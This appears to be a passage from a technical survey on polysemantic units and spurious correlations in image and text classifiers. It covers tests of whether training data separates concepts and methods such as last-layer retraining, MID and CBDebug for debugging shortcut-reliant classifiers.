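Concept induction tests one label at a time. Gupta and Kumar instead try to measure whether a unit's strongest responses fall into separate groups. For each unit in two late stages of ResNet-50, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them to points with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five clusters. They then calculated three scores:

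- **Separation (S)** compares each patch's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b. The score is the average of (b − a) ÷ max(a, b).
- **Agreement with classes (Q)** measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- **Distinctness (D)** takes the two text descriptions that CLIP matches most closely to each cluster and subtracts the second match from the first. A large gap suggests that the cluster has one clear name.

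Each score can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare it with 20 randomised versions. They convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 and multiply the three:

calibrated score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = (score − random average) ÷ random standard deviation

index = calibrated S × calibrated Q × calibrated D

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a unit with three such scores has an index of 0.125. If all three scores are two standard deviations above chance, the index is about 0.68.

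A randomly chosen real unit had a higher index than a randomised one with probability 0.987 in the later stage and 0.940 in the earlier stage. The units' top patches therefore have structure, but a unit with one meaning can have structured patches too. To show that the index measures polysemanticity, researchers would have to compare its values between units already known to be mixed and units known to be unmixed.

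The calibration of S also can't work as described. Gupta and Kumar randomise the points by rotating them all together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters should be as well separated as before, apart from any randomness in the clustering procedure. Yet S alone separated real units from randomised ones perfectly in the later stage, so their program may have done something other than what they describe.

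The rankings are also unstable. With 40 patches per unit instead of 50, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.42. Changing CLIP's text encoder gave distinctness scores that had a correlation of 0.21 with the originals.

Gupta and Kumar then tested the clusters on ten units with a high index. In an image, they found the patch that activated the unit most and replaced it with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while a patch from the unit's other cluster or from an unrelated unit lowered it. Inserting a patch from the same cluster elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position.

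This confirms that the difference between the clusters affects the unit's activation, but it isn't clear evidence that the unit responds to both. If it did, a patch from the other cluster should also activate it, at least more than an unrelated patch would. The other patch may have clashed with the surrounding image, or it may have activated the unit, but less strongly. A better test would place patches from both clusters and unrelated patches on the same plain background.

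### Checking whether a mixture is real

The easiest check is to label the unit again using a second probe dataset, as long as both datasets contain both concepts and use the same names for them. If the label changes, the researcher can look for a second concept, an unrecorded concept, or a gap in one of the datasets.

Images that contain only one of the concepts can distinguish between these possibilities. A probe dataset of cows on grass and empty beaches gives the same result for all three of the units below, but adding cows on sand and empty meadows separates them:

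| The unit responds to | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Empty meadow | Empty beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Cows on grass only | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Either cows or grass | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |

The photographs should otherwise differ as little as possible. If all the empty meadows were photographed at dusk, a unit that responds only to daylight scenes would seem not to respond to grass.

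Researchers should also sample images from the full range of activations. The top images for the "snowy mountain" unit might all show snowy mountains, while images sampled at lower activations would reveal its weak responses to many other things. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their index can miss mixtures that appear only at moderate activations. However, very weak responses may not affect the network's output.

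Interventions can test whether a unit only appears to respond to several concepts. Covering the cow in a photograph while leaving the grass shows whether the unit's activation depends on the cow. Setting the unit's activation to its average shows whether the rest of the network uses it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* applied the second method to groups of 142 units in GPT-2. Setting units that respond to one sense of a word to their averages made the model worse at predicting sentences with that sense. Doing the same to units that respond to both senses had little effect on predictions for either. Those units would not count as polysemantic under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which requires a unit to affect the network's behaviour for both concepts.

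## Testing whether training data can tell two concepts apart

A data-sufficiency test checks whether a dataset contains the examples and labels that a network would need to tell two concepts apart. The term describes a family of checks rather than an established procedure. Elsewhere, "sufficiency" usually means having enough examples. *How to measure dataset sufficiency for image classification*, a guide to the DataEval software tool, explains how to extrapolate a model's accuracy from a small dataset to a larger one. *Exploring a Datasets Statistical Effect Size Impact on Model Performance* (2025) also treats sufficiency as a matter of sample size. A dataset can be large enough by that standard and still not separate two concepts. For example, cows and grass always appear together in a million photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand.

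To test whether training data is enough to distinguish two concepts, researchers can count the combinations of concepts in the data, train a network on only the suspect part of each image, count the interpretations of the concepts that fit all the labels, or train several networks and see where they disagree. Some of these tests involve training, but only to learn about the data. Dorrell and colleagues' ellipse test is another such test, though its exact result holds only for linear autoencoders.

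### Counting the combinations

A coverage test counts how often each combination of the two concepts and the label occurs. For the imaginary cow dataset, the full table has eight cells:

| Photograph shows | Labelled "cow" | Labelled "camel" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cow on grass | 480 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | 0 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 500 |

Five cells are empty, and four of them must be, because each photograph is labeled with the animal it shows. More photographs could fill only the fifth, camels on grass. Some concepts also leave a gap that no photograph can fill. For example, every picture of a smile also shows a face, although a face can appear without a smile.

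*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) formalizes this test for any number of attributes. The user chooses a minimum count, and the program looks for combinations that fall below it. To keep the list short, it reports a combination only if every more general version reaches the minimum. With a minimum of 25, it would report both camels on grass and cows on sand, because the dataset has plenty of examples of each animal and each background. With a minimum of 10, it would report only camels on grass. Two concepts are easy to check by hand, but 20 concepts that are each present or absent have more than a million combinations. The paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to list every gap.

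If the table covers the whole training set, an empty cell means that the network never saw that combination. But someone who annotates only a random sample has to allow for chance. A combination that makes up a share p of the data is absent from n independent random examples with probability:

P(absent) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A combination with a true frequency of 1 in 1,000 is absent from 3,000 random examples about 5 per cent of the time, and from 1,000 examples about 37 per cent of the time. The same combination would occur about 1,300 times in a training set the size of ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs, so an empty cell in a small sample is weak evidence that the full training set lacks the combination.

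By the same arithmetic, one would have to collect about 15,700 photographs at random to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least ten examples in a cell. Jermyn's toy networks needed roughly ten appearances to learn a concept. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, count for less.

If a complete table has an empty cell, no training example penalises the network for getting that combination wrong, though the network may still get it right if it ignores the ground. If every cell has examples, the dataset contains evidence against the shortcut, but this evidence may be too weak to affect training.

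LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this can happen. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ. The third number matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. Every combination of the first three numbers occurs, so the data pass a coverage test.

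They trained a two-layer network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the third number matches the label and zero on the rest. This happens even with enough examples that the network would learn the correct rule if the third number carried no information. The shortcut has an advantage because it uses only one number, while the rule uses two. When λ stayed constant, preliminary evidence suggested that the network eventually learned the rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

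### Training on the suspect part alone

A shortcut-only test measures how well the suspect part of the input predicts the label by itself. For the cow dataset, a researcher could cover every animal with a grey box, train a network on what remains, and test it on new photographs covered the same way. The ground alone predicts 98 per cent of the labels, so this network should do well, and an ordinary classifier could also get most labels right without learning what a cow looks like. The boxes should have the same shape for both animals, because a box cut to a camel's outline would reveal the hump.

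Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a well-known early experiment of this kind. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and blanked out the pixels that mattered least to each prediction until only 5 per cent remained. The networks stayed as confident as before, or became slightly more so. New networks trained on only these pixels were almost as accurate as networks trained on full images:

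| What a ResNet18 was trained and tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Full images | 95.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen using a trained network | 95.0% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 51.3% |

Four people who looked at images with 5 per cent of their pixels averaged 19.2 per cent accuracy. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10 per cent of the pixels reached 71.4 per cent accuracy, compared with about 77.5 per cent for a standard network on full images. The pixels that sufficed for a confident prediction were concentrated along the borders of the photographs, away from most of the objects. Carter and colleagues concluded that border pixels suffice to train and test on ImageNet, although they kept different pixels in each image rather than a fixed frame.

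These results are weaker evidence about the datasets than they seem. A trained network had processed each whole image before the pixels were chosen, so the positions of the remaining pixels could reveal which class it had predicted. A new network could learn to use those positions even if the pixels' colours carried little information about the class. Carter and colleagues found that pixels chosen with one type of network also worked for training another, but this doesn't rule out such a leak. Random pixels can't leak the class in this way, and they still gave about five times the accuracy of guessing. However, they often fall on the object, so they don't test the background.

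In a clean version of the test, high accuracy shows that a network can fit the labels without learning the object, except perhaps on the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. It does not show that a network trained on whole images will ignore the object, nor does it identify which part of the input is the shortcut. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared how well the intended features and the spurious features separated the labels in several datasets. The difference was marginal by one measure, and the spurious features sometimes did as well or better, so someone still has to decide which features the classifier should use.

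Low accuracy shows that the suspect part is not enough by itself, if the network was able to learn from it. But a network may still need that part. Suppose the label is whether an animal is on its usual ground, and all four combinations of animal and ground are equally common. Neither the animal nor the ground alone predicts the label better than chance, but a network needs both to predict it.

### Counting the readings that fit the labels

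Even a dataset with every combination of two concepts may not separate them, because the labels may not depend on the difference. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops at the right times. This is a reasoning shortcut, an incorrect reading of the concepts that gives the correct labels.

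Reasoning shortcuts are easiest to study in concept-based models, which first convert an image into a list of concepts and then compute the label from that list. An identifiability test asks whether the labels allow only one reading of the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) derived a way to count the alternatives when the rule from concepts to labels is fixed:

shortcuts = readings that give the right label for every combination in the training data − 1

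The subtracted reading is the correct one. Suppose a model reports an animal and a type of ground, and its label is simply the animal. The cow dataset then allows these readings:

| Photograph shows | Readings that fit the labels | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Cow on grass | Cow on grass, cow on sand | 2 |
| Cow on sand | Cow on grass, cow on sand | 2 |
| Camel on sand | Camel on grass, camel on sand | 2 |
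| Camel on grass (absent from the data) | Any of the four combinations | 4 |

The choices are independent, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings fit, and 31 of them are shortcuts. In 16 of these 32 readings, the model reports a cow whenever a photograph contains a cow or grass. Its "cow" concept then behaves like the mixed unit that responds to either one alone.

Adding one photograph of a camel on grass, labelled "camel", reduces the number of readings to 16. All 16 are correct about the animal, but 15 are wrong about the ground in at least one combination because the label doesn't depend on the ground. If the labels named both the animal and the ground, only the correct reading would remain. Separating the two concepts therefore requires both the added photograph and more informative labels.

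The number of readings that fit the data also depends on which readings the model can learn. Marconato and colleagues describe a task with two binary digits, in which the label indicates whether the digits differ. If the model can read the pair in any way, 16 readings fit all four combinations. If it must read each digit separately and in the same way, only the correct reading and one that swaps 0 and 1 fit. Under that same restriction, only the correct reading fits if the label is the sum of the digits.

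Ordinary classifiers also have to learn the rule that maps concepts to labels, which allows more shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the count to models that learn both the concepts and the rule. In one task, a model has to determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, but the training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can convert even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair and the wrong answer for the missing ones. When the digits run from 0 to 4, the general task has 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model also learns the rule.

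Larger tasks need a program, such as countrss, which comes with *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). It expresses the task as a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions. If there is more than one, the task has shortcuts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) search directly for incorrect readings that satisfy the rules. They prove that deciding whether any exist is as hard as a class of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

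They also show that checking two concepts at a time can miss a shortcut. In one example, three images must show consecutive digits, with 0 coming after 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but replacing every digit with the next one does not.

A count of zero gives the strongest guarantee of any of these tests. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that when the count is zero, every model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts, apart from their names and order. The proof assumes, among other things, that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The guarantee covers the concepts the model outputs, not the units in the layers that compute them. When the count is above zero, a model can reach perfect accuracy with incorrect concepts, though it may still learn the correct ones.

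### Training several networks

At least two classifiers make no mistakes on the cow dataset. One labels a photograph "cow" if it contains a cow, and the other if it contains a cow or grass. They disagree only about camels on grass. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

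D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model must use the spurious correlation to be as accurate as possible. In an underspecified case, an equally accurate model without the shortcut exists, but the training data don't favor it. They link this to a "lack of positivity", a statistical term for combinations missing from the data.

Researchers can test for underspecification by training several networks with different random seeds and comparing them on images that break the correlation. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on ordinary images, altered images, and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings:

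| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which networks would perform best on the altered ones. Pairs of networks also gave different answers for 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary images from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to give different answers. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons of medical imaging models should allow for this variation between seeds.

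To tell cows from grass, the test needs a few photographs of camels on grass, far fewer than retraining would. If some networks label these photographs "cow" and others "camel", the training data did not tell the two concepts apart. If all the networks agree, the data may still not have done so, because the networks may share a bias toward one concept. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, for example, nearly every seed leads to the same shortcut.

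Changing the training algorithm as well as the seed makes the test stricter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two common training algorithms, SGD and Adam, on artificial data with a complex intended feature and a simple spurious one. The network trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature, while the one trained with Adam learned more of the intended feature.

### From a dataset to a unit

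A correlation in the data may have no effect on a particular network. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied this possibility in text classifiers. They had a language model propose simple patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and counted how often each pattern occurred with each label. They kept the patterns whose association with a label was too strong to attribute to chance and rechecked them on held-out examples. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds that one sentence contradicted the other were 2.86 times as high when "never" was present.

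Researchers tested whether a network used a pattern by editing it out of the text, while preserving the meaning, and measuring the change in the prediction. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, the language model BERT relied on nine and the similar RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same examples. In a sentiment task, the network used none of the patterns, even though they were correlated with the labels. No one could have predicted these differences from a table of the data.

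A network that uses both concepts may represent them with one mixed unit or two separate ones. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept λ constant, their network seemed to use separate groups of units for the rule and the shortcut.

A unit can also respond to two unrelated concepts when the dataset has enough information to tell them apart. ImageNet has ample evidence to distinguish lipstick from boars, yet ResNet-50 has a unit that responds to both.

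## Changing the data to debug a classifier

A gap in the training data matters most when a classifier is used on images that break the correlation. Debugging such a classifier usually follows a cycle. Someone finds a suspect concept, such as grass, and checks that the classifier relies on it. They then add images that separate the concept from the label, or give more weight to existing ones, and retrain. They measure whether the classifier has improved and, less often, whether its units have changed.

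Average accuracy is a poor measure of improvement. A classifier that labels the hypothetical cow photographs by the ground alone gets 98 per cent of them right but misclassifies every cow on sand. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious concept where the classifier does worst. The test images must include every combination, even those missing from the training set.

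Much of this work uses Waterbirds, a collection made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training 95 per cent of each kind appear on the matching background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, changed the share of exceptions without changing the number of training images. A ResNet-18 trained on each version had these accuracies:

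| Exceptions in each class | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

Five per cent is about 240 images. Including them doubled the accuracy on waterbirds on land, but it was still below 50 per cent, so having every combination in the dataset was not enough.

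A classifier that used only the background would get nearly every mismatched bird wrong. The one trained with no exceptions got 22 to 34 per cent of them right, and Le and colleagues conclude that it had also learned something about the birds. However, its starting weights came from ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, so it may have learned to tell birds from backgrounds before it was trained on Waterbirds.

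### Finding a suspect concept

A coverage test can examine only the concepts that someone has listed. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead search a trained network for concepts that nobody expected. SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate each unit most, converts them to points with CLIP and averages the points. CLIP can also convert a phrase such as "palm tree" to a point, so the program can score every unit against every phrase:

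score = similarity to the phrase − similarity to an empty phrase

It also estimates how much each unit contributes to a class's score. Units that contribute a lot and match no expected phrase are worth inspecting by eye.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet identified the class "ox" using units for curved horns and rough fur, but also units for palm trees, carts, Indian people and watermarks. This reliance probably came from the training photographs, many of which show farmers working with oxen. Dreyer and colleagues then examined 26 more classes and found that the model relied on some spurious or background concept for every one, such as snow for "shovel".

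Averaging can hide a polysemantic unit. The average for a unit that responds to lipstick and boars lies between the two and may match neither phrase. The ox study may contain an example, because it links unit 179 in one layer both to long-furred animals on grass and to Indian people. Either the unit is polysemantic or one of the unit numbers is an error.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for suspect connections between concepts. They study vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. They train a second network to reproduce some of the transformer's calculations using only a few active features at a time, then measure the connection between two features in different layers:

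strength = share of images in which both are active × weight connecting them

The weight is the same for every image, but the share depends on which images are used. Two concepts that often occur together will therefore have a stronger connection, even if the network makes little use of that connection.

To check that the connections matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten features most strongly connected to a class with their average activations. Across 50 ImageNet classes, this reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60 to 22 per cent. Choosing the features by weight alone reduced accuracy only to 48 per cent, and choosing them by co-occurrence alone reduced it to 50 per cent, so the product of weight and co-occurrence is better than either alone for identifying important features. The drop was smaller in two other transformers.

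*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a transformer's "freight car" feature to earlier features, including one for graffiti.

### Checking that the classifier relies on it

A suspect concept may have little effect on the output. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICON Decomposition* that methods testing one concept at a time also flag concepts merely correlated with the outcome or with each other.

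For the ox classifier, Dreyer and colleagues generated images that contained one or all of three suspect concepts (a palm tree, a cart and an Indian person) but no ox. They measured how often a real ox image got a higher "ox" score than a generated one. It did so more than 98 per cent of the time when the generated images contained only one of the concepts, and 91 per cent of the time when they contained all three. "Ox" was among the top five predictions for over half of the images with all three.

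UNMASK, which edits suspect patterns out of text, first checks examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. If the network predicts that usual label more often than expected on these examples, UNMASK tests the effect of removing the pattern. The pattern passes if its removal lowers the predicted probability of that label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

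A network doesn't always use the strongest correlation in its data. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when one sentence contained "always" or "every" and the other "never" or "no", but the test did not show that BERT or RoBERTa used this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried to correct a film-review classifier for patterns it did not use, and its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 92.1 to 91.9 per cent.

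The edits are imperfect. In a manual check of 100, 6 changed the correct label. If a text contained several suspect patterns, the procedure usually removed them together, so it may overstate the effect of each.

### Retraining only the last layer

The repair that takes the least compute is deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022. They leave the units unchanged by freezing every layer except the last, then fit new weights from the units to the classes on a small dataset in which the spurious concept no longer predicts the label.

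Le and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin dataset, coloured patches appear beside 47 per cent of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The researchers pasted patches into some test images to fill the missing combination. Worst-group accuracy rose in all four cases:

| Network and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% | 71% |
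| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% |
| Vision transformer, skin lesions | 16% | 76% |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% |

The units did not change, so they must already have carried enough information to recognise the birds and lesions. This counts against the claim that training on poorly separated concepts produces a unit that responds to both. It doesn't rule out mixed units, though, because the last layer can combine several of them:

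| Units available | Weights that recover "cow" |
|---|---|
| cow; grass | 1 and 0 |
| cow + grass; grass | 1 and −1 |
| cow + grass only | None |

In the middle case, one unit mixes cows and grass, but retraining the last layer still works perfectly. The method's success is therefore evidence only against the version of the argument in which cows and grass have become inseparable throughout the layer.

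Pretraining weakens the evidence further, since these networks also started from ImageNet weights. Chew and Wang trained theirs from random weights on the images that join a digit to an object. They measured how much of the effect on the output came from the object, with the following results:

| Treatment | Object's share |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6% |
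| Last convolutional layer also retrained | 85.7% |
| Averaging over positions replaced, then retrained | 95.2% |
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% |

Retraining the last layer removed less than half of the digit's excess influence. The fourth treatment worked much better because it replaced the average with a module that learned which positions to count. This helped because the digit and the object activated a channel at different positions. Training the same module to predict the digit reduced the object's share to 6.1 per cent, so the frozen layers contained ample information about both. On coloured digits, where the two concepts occupy the same pixels, the module had no clear advantage over retraining the last layer.

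The results for text also vary by task. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns found by UNMASK to build balanced groups of online comments. Retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised its worst-group accuracy at detecting toxic comments from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. The published figure for groups labelled by people is 70.1 per cent. On MNLI, the same repair lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making BERT more robust. Retraining the whole network with a different method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on a test where overlapping words are misleading.

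### Looking near the decision boundary

Building a balanced dataset normally requires knowing which images break the correlation. O'Mahony and colleagues found a way to look for them without labelling the spurious concept. The idea came from their experiment with DSprites, a collection of white shapes, in which they could set how often squares appeared on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

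With no bias, position did not predict shape. At a bias level of 0.4, about 60 per cent of the training images had the shape in its expected place, because some randomly placed shapes also landed there. The network still did well on images without the correlation, slightly better than one trained with no bias. With stronger bias, accuracy on these images fell towards chance.

At the 0.4 level, images with shapes in the same position had somewhat similar activations in the layer before the classifier. The network had encoded position, though this did not visibly reduce its accuracy.

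As that experiment showed, images with scores near zero can reveal a bias that the top images hide. They are useful for repair because they often break the correlation. In the cow example, a cow on sand might score just above zero for "cow", and a camel on grass just below. The method, called MID, has four steps:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each class, keep the images with scores near zero.
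3. Remove likely labelling errors, sort the rest into clusters and have a person look at a few images from each.
4. Retrain the last layer on a balanced selection from the clusters.

The task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, was to recognise blond hair. Blond men made up only 1 per cent of the training images. One cluster contained hair between brown and blond, and another had poor lighting or other oddities. A third showed blond people with short hair and masculine features, which revealed the spurious correlation.

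| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% | 98.1% | 47.8% | 95.4% |
| GEORGE, which also infers the groups | 76.2% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| MID | 87.8% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Last layer retrained with known groups | 90.2% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 85.4% |

The gain on CelebA came with a 4.5-point drop in average accuracy. MID also needs a person to recognise what the members of a cluster have in common. Like any method that retrains only the last layer, it can't split a polysemantic unit.

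### Reweighting images and adding new ones

Changing the units requires retraining more of the network. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, study classifiers that first score an image for a set of concepts and then predict the label from those scores. A user marks the concepts that should not matter, such as "beach" for a bird. Their method, CBDebug, then gives each training image a weight:

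weight = frequency expected if label and concept were independent ÷ actual frequency

The method estimates this ratio by training a small classifier to distinguish the real dataset from one with shuffled labels. For the cow dataset, exact counts give these weights:

| Photograph | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cow on grass | 480 | 0.50 | 240 |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 13 | 260 |
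| Camel on sand | 500 | 0.52 | 260 |
| Camel on grass | 0 | None | 0 |

Each cow on sand now counts 26 times as much as a cow on grass, so an oddity in one of those 20 photographs could have a large effect. Reweighting also can't add photographs to the empty cell, so every photograph with grass still shows a cow. A classifier that used only the ground would be right on 66 per cent of the weighted photographs.

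CBDebug therefore also alters images that fit the correlation, by pasting or blending in pictures of the unwanted concepts. Adding grass to a photograph of a camel, for example, would fill the empty cell for camels on grass. The composite may look unnatural, but it gives the network evidence that grass can appear without the label "cow".

Six people marked concepts in two kinds of classifier. PIP-Net learns its concepts as recurring image patches, and the other, Post-hoc CBM, uses CLIP to score written concepts. Enouen and Galhotra report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another collection with a known spurious correlation:

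| Classifier and dataset | Original | Marked concepts removed | Then retrained normally | CBDebug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Retraining on the original data tends to bring the shortcut back. After users removed background concepts from Post-hoc CBM, ordinary retraining made "water" and "bamboo" important instead, while CBDebug made bird features important, such as a duck-like body. The Waterbirds result for Post-hoc CBM is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting alone did slightly better at 55.6 per cent.

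Removing units is a weak substitute for changing the data, as a skin-cancer classifier examined by Dreyer and colleagues shows. The classifier relied on rulers, plasters and reddish skin. They removed 40 of the 512 units in its next-to-last layer that matched such artefacts. Separately, they retrained the classifier after removing affected training images and pasting artificial artefacts onto random ones, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, but only retraining greatly reduced the effect of the artefacts. Without the 40 units, adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 per cent.

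### Scoring individual units

Worst-group accuracy says little about how the units themselves have changed. To examine those, Le and colleagues calculate a neuron spurious score from a heat map that marks which parts of an image drive a unit's activation:

score = average over images of (heat-map area on the spurious concept ÷ total heat-map area)

In the skin-lesion network, scores in the last layer before the classifier ranged from 0 to 0.8. High-scoring units consistently responded to the coloured patch and low-scoring ones to the lesion. Units with intermediate scores responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others, so they are the most likely to be mixed.

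The score measures where a unit's heat map falls, which isn't always what the unit responds to. On Waterbirds, a heat map spread evenly over the picture would give a score equal to the share of the picture covered by background, even if the unit didn't respond to backgrounds. Confirming an intermediate score therefore requires images that change one concept at a time. *NeuronTune* (2025) instead scores units using their activations and the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, and cautions that a unit it flags may also carry the wanted concept.

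Disconnecting the units with scores above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy on the skin images only from 37 to 40 per cent. Retraining the last layer raised it to 71 per cent and left 80 per cent of the layer's weights at zero, but the average score of the units still in use barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. A unit for the unwanted concept can be useful if the last layer subtracts it from a mixed unit, as in the cow and grass example. This may be why retraining helped without favouring low-scoring units.

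The spurious concept extended beyond the last layer. Le and colleagues left out benign images with patches and searched the whole network for connections that were then unnecessary. Removing these connections also lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 57 to 49 per cent, so some connections mattered both for patches and for recognising cancer. A method that removed connections throughout the network raised worst-group accuracy to 73 per cent and lowered the average score to 0.18.

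Vision transformers had few units that clearly represented the spurious concept. Their heat maps were more spread out, and the average score was 0.23 for the skin images and 0.14 for Waterbirds. Some components that pass information between image patches linked lesions to the coloured patches, so the two concepts may begin to mix before the last layer.

### Does a polysemantic unit split?

No published study seems to take a known polysemantic unit in an image classifier, add examples that separate its concepts, retrain the network and check whether the unit splits in two. The closest evidence suggests that the network is more likely to drop a concept it no longer needs than to split the unit, as Chew and Wang's network did with digits. After CBDebug, concepts for parts of birds replaced two of PIP-Net's most active concepts, both for bamboo.

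Something similar happens to single units during training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* follows units in a network trained on coloured digits. Their reliance on colour grew, then dropped abruptly after a large weight update. Mistakes on digits with an unusual colour probably caused such updates, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Those digits may have made the units rely less on colour, but there is no sign that separate colour units replaced them.

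A direct experiment could extend the design that Nicolson and colleagues used for red triangles from directions to individual units. It needs datasets that match in everything except which concepts appear together. For example, each of these has 1,000 cows, 1,000 camels, 1,000 grass backgrounds and 1,000 sand backgrounds:

| Exceptions | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand |
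|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 990 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Researchers would train networks from scratch on each dataset, using the same random starting points (say, 20) each time. They would do this once with labels that name only the animal and once with labels that name both the animal and the ground. Only the second set of labels would favor a separate unit for grass.

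The same test images, with all four combinations in equal numbers, would then serve for every network. For each unit, two differences matter:

response to cow alone = activation on cows on sand − activation on camels on sand

response to grass alone = activation on camels on grass − activation on camels on sand

A unit is mixed if both differences exceed a threshold fixed in advance. If neither does but the unit responds to cows on grass, it represents only the compound. Units for camels or sand need the equivalent comparisons. Counting the kinds of unit in each network would distinguish a split from a concept that merely drops out:

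| Effect of the exceptions | Mixed units | Units for cow alone | Units for grass alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The units split | Fewer | More | More |
| Grass drops out | Fewer | More | No increase |
| No effect | Same | Same | Same |

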